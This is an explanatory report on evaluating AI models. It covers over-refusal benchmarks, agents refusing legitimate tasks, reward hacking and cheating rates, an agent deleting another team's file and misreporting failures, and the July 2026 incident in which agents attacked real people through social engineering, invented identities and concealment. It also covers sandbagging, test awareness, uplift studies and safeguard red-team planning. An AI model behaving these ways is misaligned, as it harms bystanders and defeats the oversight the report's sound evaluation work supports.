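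In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts of ten types that resemble dangerous requests. One type uses words with two meanings, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. They added 200 unsafe prompts because a model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. They labelled every reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt, apparently because it reacted to single words such as "kill" rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

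Cui and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts for *OR-Bench*. A language model wrote harmful requests and reworked them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and a panel of models removed by vote any that were still harmful, leaving 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of these form a hard set, which several leading models of the time had refused. Another 600 harmful prompts serve the same purpose as the unsafe ones in XSTest. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. A developer who reduces over-refusal may therefore only have made the model more likely to comply in general. To show that the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the developer has to report both refusal rates.

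Neither set measures how often customers will see the model refuse. Both consist of awkward cases, and Cui and colleagues chose the prompts in the hard set because models had refused them, which partly explains a high refusal rate on that set. Labels can also be wrong. One of the prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues inspected was a question about dating apps that had been labelled harmful. Both sets also use single questions, whereas an agent can refuse a whole task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that some models refused legitimate research tasks. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models.) The insurer would do better to collect a few hundred of its own distressing claims and read the model's responses to them.

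### High scores and rejected work

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch gave them and four other models tasks from its own office and graded the results by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be wary of letting them do the grading.

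An October round with older models shows how the grading works. According to Mantell and Stewart, it had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders scored each piece of work against a rubric, a list of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

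In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like that could earn most of its marks for its plan, code and layout and still mislead its readers.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, and developers sometimes train for the benchmarks. An index also averages over jobs that a buyer may not need. GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but Lee pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering.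 A company that chose a model for programming by its overall score would have picked the weaker one for that job.

Epoch's own test consists of eleven tasks from one research group, so it cannot show how large the gap would be at a law firm. The score also leaves out work that Epoch already hands to models, since Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. For Epoch's purposes, though, the test is close to ideal, because it uses the tasks and standard that a model would face on the job.

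The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals in 23 fields had completed for pay, and gave the same briefs to AI agents. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. Each project is scored as a pass or a fail, so an agent gets no credit for a partly finished project. In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Poor quality was a problem in 45.6% of the failures, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

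Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Fable 5.2 that the model had a pass rate of 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. With 240 projects, the margin of error for 41.3% is about 6 points, so chance does not explain the lead. Pass rates are much higher than in 2025, but a client who forwarded Fable 5.2's work without reading it would still send out something worse than a professional's work more than half the time.

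### What else the agent did

An agent with access to files, accounts and e-mail can do damage while completing its task, even with no attacker involved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. An agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A tester who checked only the free space would pass this run, just as testers who checked only the sound and picture passed Thompson and Whittaker's media player.

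The evaluator can catch such side effects without new runs. Before each run, a program can record the state of everything the agent can change. Afterwards it can list what changed and every message the agent sent, and the evaluator compares that list with what the task required. For the insurer, the evaluator would expect one letter and one note on the customer's file, but not a new bank account number there.

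Each run then has one score for the task and another for side effects, and the evaluator should not combine them. Suppose one agent succeeds in 87% of runs and does damage in 2%, while another succeeds in 85% and does none. Subtracting the damage rate from the success rate gives both agents a score of 85, although most insurers would clearly prefer the second.

Cheating affects the results on both questions, whether the model does the job and what else it does. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and reaches the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. Researchers also use the term reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, applies to a problem in training, when a model finds an unintended solution that still earns a high reward. For example, a coding agent that has to make a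 program pass its tests may write the expected answers into the program. The task score then overstates what the agent can do, and the user gets a program that does not work.

Researchers have several ways to detect when an agent takes a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, uses hidden tests, a second model as judge, and a check on whether the agent edited the test files. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in ordinary computing tasks so that a program can record whether an agent took one. This makes shortcut use easy to count reliably, but an agent may also find shortcuts that nobody planted.

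Any single detector of cheating will probably miss cases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, compared a model that read transcripts with a rule that flagged suspiciously high scores. Both found the same two cases of cheating, the model found two more, and the rule found one more. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation here, 4 × 3 / 2, suggests six cases, one of which neither method found. The estimate is very rough with numbers this small, and it assumes that the two methods miss cases independently, but METR also thought its count might be far too low. Evaluators can measure how much their own detectors miss using METR's *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 labelled transcripts, about two-thirds of them public.

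AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out as well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reports a more encouraging result, with an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. The tasks and models differed, which may account for the disagreement. But even at 72%, someone who reads only the reasoning will miss more than a quarter of the cases, so evaluators need a full log of what the agent did.

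### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* offers a current measure for ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The results in early December 2026 included these:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
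| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer can't rely much on the order of neighbouring models. But chance does not explain the difference between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

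In other tests, Thaman found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models, on tasks with several steps and various tools. Every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate is about 3 points, too wide to separate it from GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than capability.

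How often agents cheat also depends heavily on their circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An insurer that plans to run forty agents with a shared notebook therefore learns little from testing one agent alone.

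### The July 2026 incident

One AISI test had side effects on people who had no connection with it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them, using seven models and 122 runs. Because this was a dangerous-capability test, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had also given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

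In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

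Nobody had asked the agent to do any of this. It was trying to solve the exercise, and AISI was a legitimate user with a good reason to set it. As with the break-in at Hugging Face, the harm occurred without an attacker, and something similar could happen to a company that gives an agent a hard task and an internet connection.

A faulty prompt contributed by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. During an earlier impossible task, a model had run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not explicitly told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Such an instruction might have helped, though MIRI notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions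 not to cheat even while referring to them in their reasoning.

None of this would have shown up in a success score, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It is now building monitors that can block an action during a run.

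GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in a single run, which leaves nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. That rate is a poor guide to what a fresh Mythos 5 agent would do, because the runs were not independent and most of the actions came from one sustained effort. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Evaluators who want independent runs must clear away what agents leave outside the test machine as well as inside it.

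Complete logs let evaluators search for incidents after testing, even across millions of transcripts. After Claude models reached the open internet by mistake in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a large body of transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

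AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not reduce its attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A tester who had only asked the model about right and wrong could easily have passed it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but AISI found in a September study that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

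### Whether the model can tell a test from real use

The newer Claude models also more often produced statements that they were in a test, so the improvement is hard to interpret. They may be less likely to attack strangers, or they may be better at detecting a test and behave well during one, in which case the test makes them look safer than they are.

A test can also exaggerate the danger, because an agent that thinks it is in a game may do things it would not do to people it thought were real. AISI cannot be certain when the Mythos 5 agent thought it was in a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue.

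The replays are inconclusive. A model that attacks just as often after reading that the target is real may attack whether or not the target is real, or it may not treat the statement as true, since a tester could also have written it.

Evaluators can search the logs for remarks about testing, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because models often leave even their cheating out of their reasoning. They can also ask models to sort test transcripts from real ones. Souly and colleagues built scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real deployment, which makes good behaviour in those scenarios more convincing. Evaluators can also run the same tasks with and without a detail that gives away the test, such as a customer whose address is 123 Test Street, and compare each pair of results. If side effects are more common without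 the detail, the model probably behaved better with it because it recognised the test, and the lower rate does not predict what will happen in real use.

Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic by basing them on real incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and exceeding the agent's remit. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users. Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43%, while 17% of the reports involve destructive actions and 6% involve reward hacking. A test for cheating alone would miss most of what these users complained about. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs went without incident, so they can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur.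 But the insurer could take a report of an agent deleting the wrong records and recreate the situation with claims files.

The insurer also needs enough runs to catch rare events. If an agent damages something once in 1,000 claims, a test of 1,000 independent runs has a 37% chance of showing no damage. The insurer should therefore keep recording what the agent changes after release, when real customers supply the scenarios and there is no test for the model to recognise.

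## Testing what harm a model could enable with its safeguards off

Unlike the travel insurer's tests, which assumed an honest customer, a dangerous-capability test assumes an abuser who has already got past the safeguards. Separate tests measure how hard the safeguards are to get past.

### Choosing the harm and the threshold

The tester first chooses a harmful outcome and a person who wants it. "Helps with cyberattacks" is too vague, because it covers both a model that saves an expert ten minutes and one that lets a teenager shut down a hospital. CSIS recommends stating the outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, and the bottleneck the model might remove. This is close to what McDermott and Fox wanted in an abuse case. CSIS compares the actor's existing money, skills and equipment to the lower rungs of a ladder, to which a model may add a few more. A propagandist with a model still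 needs an audience, and someone who has learned how uranium enrichment works still needs centrifuges.

The tester then breaks the outcome into tasks. How much the model helps with the bottleneck matters more than how many tasks it can do. Suppose a plan has three independent tasks, which a novice would complete with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 2%. The plan succeeds 0.9% of the time. A model that makes the second task certain only doubles this, to 1.8%. A model that raises the third task from 2% to 20% multiplies it by ten, to 9%, even though the novice still fails that task four times in five.

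Next, the tester removes the safeguards, either by using a helpful-only version of the model or by having the developer switch off the filters. The tester should report which method they used, because a model without filters may still refuse as a result of its training. In the next step, elicitation, the tester gives the model suitable tools, plenty of time and several attempts, rewrites the instructions when it gets stuck, and sometimes trains it further on similar tasks.

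Finally, the tester compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI calls its highest threshold for hacking ability "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only "a high level desired goal". Somebody should fix such a threshold before the test. A developer with a launch date can usually find a reason why a score isn't alarming, and an opponent can find a reason why it is. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, argue that even a well-controlled study is hard to interpret without a threshold set in advance. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological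 and nuclear.)

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A functional test measures the model as its users will find it, while a dangerous-capability test tries to find the most that anyone could get it to do. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task. A failure may mean that the model can't do it, that the testers didn't elicit its best performance, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

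The time limit alone can change a test's result. In a test by AISI in late 2026, GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of those successes would have counted as failures.

Test results also depend on the user's skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices language models to help them solve computer-based biology problems, and the models often did better on their own. The novices evidently weren't getting the models' best work, so judging the models by the novices' answers would have underestimated what the models could do.

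Easy tasks also hide the limit of a model's abilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its simulated network attacks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 94%, which makes the two models look similar. On AISI's harder network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although AISI had hardened its network too. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two testers may mean different things by "hardened" and a setup error made AISI's network easier than intended. Still, a reader who had seen only Irregular's report would probably have expected GPT-6 Astra to fail AISI's test.

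A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that a model could do this in public evaluations and so conceal abilities that emerge after release. The cause of a low score therefore matters in a dangerous-capability test, because a model that hides an ability still has it. The cause matters less to the insurer, since a model that writes bad letters on purpose is as useless to it as one that can't write good ones.

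Testers can look for sandbagging by giving the model harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. If it writes excellent network software but fails the simplest step of a simulated attack, they should be suspicious. They can also train it briefly on a few correct answers. If its score rises by more than those examples could have taught it, it probably had the ability already. Neither check is conclusive, because a model might also hold back on the harmless tasks, or keep holding back after the extra training.

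Since testers can't establish a true ceiling, a developer may have to act without proof that a model is dangerous. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that its early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. That standard would not be acceptable for a functional claim, since the insurer wouldn't buy a model just because it couldn't rule out that the model writes good letters. Acting without proof will sometimes lead a developer to restrict a model that could not have done the harm, and the restrictions also affect people who defend networks.

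### The December 2026 network attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder network, called Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. According to *AI models crack AISI's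 hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started with a connection to the network but no account on its protected systems. The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the research section, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
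| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer.

McDermott and Fox assumed that an amateur attacker would have about 24 hours and whatever equipment one person could buy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run fits within that time and costs less than most equipment, yet the model did original research that they would have expected only from a professional attacker. An amateur who could use the model in this way would no longer fit their description.

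Whether an attacker could use a model this way depends on how the test differed from a real attack. Some differences made the task easier for the models, and others probably made it harder.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the models' chances |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Higher than a customer's |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Higher |
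| A setup error let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones | Higher |
| One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Higher |
| The network had no real users and no clutter of old software | Probably lower, since both tend to give attackers openings |
| No human guided the models, and AISI could have given them better tools and larger budgets | Lower |

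The models got through a small but well-protected network without human help, which is strong evidence of what they can do, although nobody was actively defending the network. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's unfinished runs could inflate its success rate, but eleven successes are enough to show that it could do the task. They also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because before any model had succeeded, a failure might have meant that the network had no way in.

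AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well, because the models had only a goal and devised the attack themselves. They are weaker evidence for the first part, because one simulated network differs greatly from many real ones. Most organisations also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't have.

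The results reveal much less about the product that customers can use. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged. OpenAI tests those safeguards separately and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks. The results therefore do not show that any subscriber could break into a company for $168, as a reader might conclude from the headlines. They are still useful because they indicate how much depends on the safeguards. They also apply more directly to anyone who obtains the model without them, such as a thief who copies it from OpenAI's servers.

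### From capability to harm

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Researchers call that quantity uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. (The word can also refer to useful work, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.)

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift to become a standard measure of AI safety. They complain that red-team exercises "end as soon as harmful content appears", without showing whether a person could do anything with the text. McDermott and Fox refused to call a stolen session key an abuse case for a similar reason. Red-team reports also rarely compare the result with what the same person could have done with a search engine. The complaint is fair when a developer uses red-teaming to estimate how dangerous a model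 is, but not quite fair to a red team that is testing safeguards, because the harmful text already proves that a safeguard failed.

The framework requires at least three conditions. In one, people do the task with ordinary tools such as web search. In another, the model does it alone, and in the third, people do it with the model. The main measure is a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

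A U of 1 means the model made no difference, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without the model and somebody can with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible for those people. The model-alone condition helps show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work.

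In a small study, U can easily be infinite by chance. Suppose each group has 20 people and everyone has a 5% chance of success, with or without the model. The chance that nobody succeeds without it is 0.95^20, or 36%, and the chance that at least one person succeeds with it is 64%. A model that gives no help therefore has a 23% chance (0.36 × 0.64) of setting off the warning. The ratio also doesn't show how large the danger is, since it equals 5 whether success rises from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000 or from 10% to 50%. Researchers should publish both rates as well as the ratio.

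Vaccaro and colleagues also want stricter rules for reassuring results. Missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they ask for trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, which might be a fivefold improvement. They don't accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because a tiny study will rarely find a significant difference. Researchers must instead show that any effect is below a limit they set beforehand.

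Gupta and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Amazon, show why the comparison matters. They had people with little or no training in the relevant science write plans for simulated attacks, some using only a search engine and others using a model. Another group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day, since a real plotter might already have a plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. A tester who had graded only the instructions would have warned of a danger in all four. The experts judged only written plans, and nobody tried to carry one out.

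### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people do the physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience tried to complete tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a type of virus common in gene therapy. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Participants received objectives and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions or human guidance.

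Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That makes U about 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval excludes a fivefold improvement but not a doubling. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would probably have missed a rise from 6.6% to 13%.

The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also finished it about six days sooner, and across the later tasks a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial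 because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The results were very different when the work was done entirely on a computer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. An odds ratio can make a difference look larger than it is. If 20% succeed without the model, 4.7 times the odds means 54% succeed with it, which is 2.7 times as many.

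These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial if the hard part is handling cells and materials, or if the models' mistakes matter more in laboratory work. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Cyberattacks have no laboratory stage and can take place entirely online. A high score on a simulated network is therefore fewer steps from actual harm than a high score on a biology exam.

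### Trials that take months

Critics of uplift trials can argue that the results arrive too late. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. AISI reported the first success on a weakly defended network and, less than eight months later, repeated success on a hardened one. A developer that waited for a full trial before every release would release very little, but relying on the last trial would mean using evidence about an older model.

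Vaccaro and colleagues accept that such studies can take months. They propose using past trials to find a formula that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. Finding enough trials is difficult. If each one yields a single value of U, researchers need more than five trials to begin to judge how well a formula based on five benchmarks fits. The newest models will also usually score outside the range of scores in the old trials. Benchmarks could also have misled anyone predicting the laboratory result, since leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks.

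The objection is much stronger against reassuring results than against alarming ones. A finding that a model gives no uplift may stop being useful as soon as a better model appears. But evidence of large uplift remains relevant while people can still get the old model, although the comparison changes once everyone has equally good tools. Developers can reasonably run a quick capability test on every model and save the trials for harms where the main doubt is whether people could use the help.

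### Tests that are dangerous to run

Good elicitation can make a test more dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access in the July 2026 test because a real attacker would have it, and some of them used it against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs its tests, and that it was resuming most of the paused tests. These precautions may lower a model's score, since an agent with restricted access has fewer tools than an attacker would. CSIS argues that tests should not perfectly reproduce real systems, and that evaluators should state what their results leave out.

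Press coverage has made such incidents easy to mistake for failed safety tests. Constantin's August article *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) refers to AISI in its summary as "the UK's safety lab". AISI described the agents' conduct as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although it had set up the exercise to compare two simulated networks. The earlier break-in at Hugging Face also began in a test of hacking ability. AISI had switched the filters off, so the July incident is poor evidence about whether they work, but better evidence about the agents' side effects and how well AISI contained them.

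An incident can also change what the capability score means. Any score that OpenAI's models earned with the solutions they took from Hugging Face would not measure the skill the test was meant to assess, but the break-in showed that the models could hack a real company.

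## Testing whether safeguards hold against a determined attacker

An attacker with an ordinary account would have to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards before using it for anything like the $168 attack on AISI's simulated company. To find out how hard that is, testers attack the finished product with all the safeguards a customer would face turned on.

### From an abuse case to a test plan

Suppose the travel insurer's model also drafts documents for customers, and a fraudster wants it to write a bill for hospital treatment that never happened. The abuse is complete when an insurer pays the bill. "Try to jailbreak it" is a poor instruction for a tester because it doesn't specify whom the tester is imitating or when to give up. The insurer should decide both before testing starts.

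| Part of the plan | Entry for the forged bill |
|---|---|
| Actor | Works alone, for money; uses chatbots daily and can find published jailbreaks, but has never devised one |
| Harm | An insurer pays for treatment that never took place |
| Access | Two ordinary customer accounts, with all safeguards on and no view of the filters' settings |
| Budget | 40 hours over two weeks, and $500 |
| What counts as success | Two of three claims investigators, who see the forged bill among real ones, would pay it |
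| When to stop | When the budget runs out, or when one method has produced five bills that pass; immediately if the testing reaches real customers' data |

The success rule counts an attack as successful one step before the harm occurs, because the insurer can't let its testers defraud anyone. This is still much better than counting every reply that isn't a refusal, which would include replies useless for fraud, such as a bill in the wrong currency from a hospital that doesn't exist.

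Testers on the insurer's own staff can easily have more access than the fraudster would, for example if they have read the filter's instructions. If such a tester fails, the result is more reassuring than if the tester had only the fraudster's access, but if the tester succeeds, the insurer still doesn't know whether the fraudster could have. The testers should record any extra access they had.

Testers must set the stopping rule before they begin, because both success and failure will tempt them to change it. If they stop after one lucky success, they have found a fault but don't know whether the method would work again. They also can't state how much effort the safeguards withstood if they simply continue until they get bored. They should log the time and result of every attempt, including failures, so that the insurer can work out how much effort the first success took and later check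 whether a repair has blocked the method.

The plan covers one actor. Covering a gang that includes a former employee of the insurer would require a different plan that assumes more money and some inside knowledge.

### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes this kind of testing part of a five-step process. Developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. For example, if a usage policy forbids customers from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, AISI suggests turning that into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. It also suggests specifying which threat actors the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. Under such a requirement, a customer who uses the model for a cyberattack has not only broken the policy but also exposed a failure in the safeguards that the developer needs to fix.

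A tester needs to know in detail what a safeguard is meant to block. Anthropic has published lists of what the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block, such as ransomware and exploit writing, and what they should allow, such as debugging. The classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware, so a tester who got Fable 5 to write a scam e-mail would have shown nothing about whether they work, though another safeguard may have failed.

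In the second step, developers list the safeguards they plan to use. AISI describes three types: system safeguards stop someone with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep that person out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. For the insurer, these might be a filter on the model's drafts, an identity check on new accounts, and a person whose job is to update the filter when a new jailbreak appears. The plan does not cover protection against theft of the model itself.

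Next, developers gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. AISI accepts several kinds, including red teaming, tests on existing sets of prompts and automated attacks, and wants outsiders either to collect some of the evidence or to assess it. Testers may attack the safeguards together or one at a time, but testing them one at a time can mislead. Suppose the model's training stops 90% of requests for forged bills and the filter also stops 90%. Together they stop 99% if their failures are independent, but only 90% if the same requests get past both. The insurer has to test the whole system to find out how many requests it stops.

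In the fourth step, developers plan to test again at regular intervals, because people keep devising jailbreaks. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan together are enough, and write down why. Ideally, they also show the argument to outsiders and publish a version with sensitive details removed. AISI's later paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

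The order of the steps is probably the most valuable part of this, for the same reason that a capability threshold should be fixed before the test. But the developer still chooses the requirement, and a requirement to stop only casual users is easy to satisfy. A reader should therefore examine the first step before giving credit for the third.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A tester writes a fixed attack in advance and sends it unchanged, whatever the model replies, whereas an adaptive attacker reads the replies and changes the next attempt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second message written in advance is still part of a fixed attack, because it would be the same for any reply. The report comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that tests safeguards.

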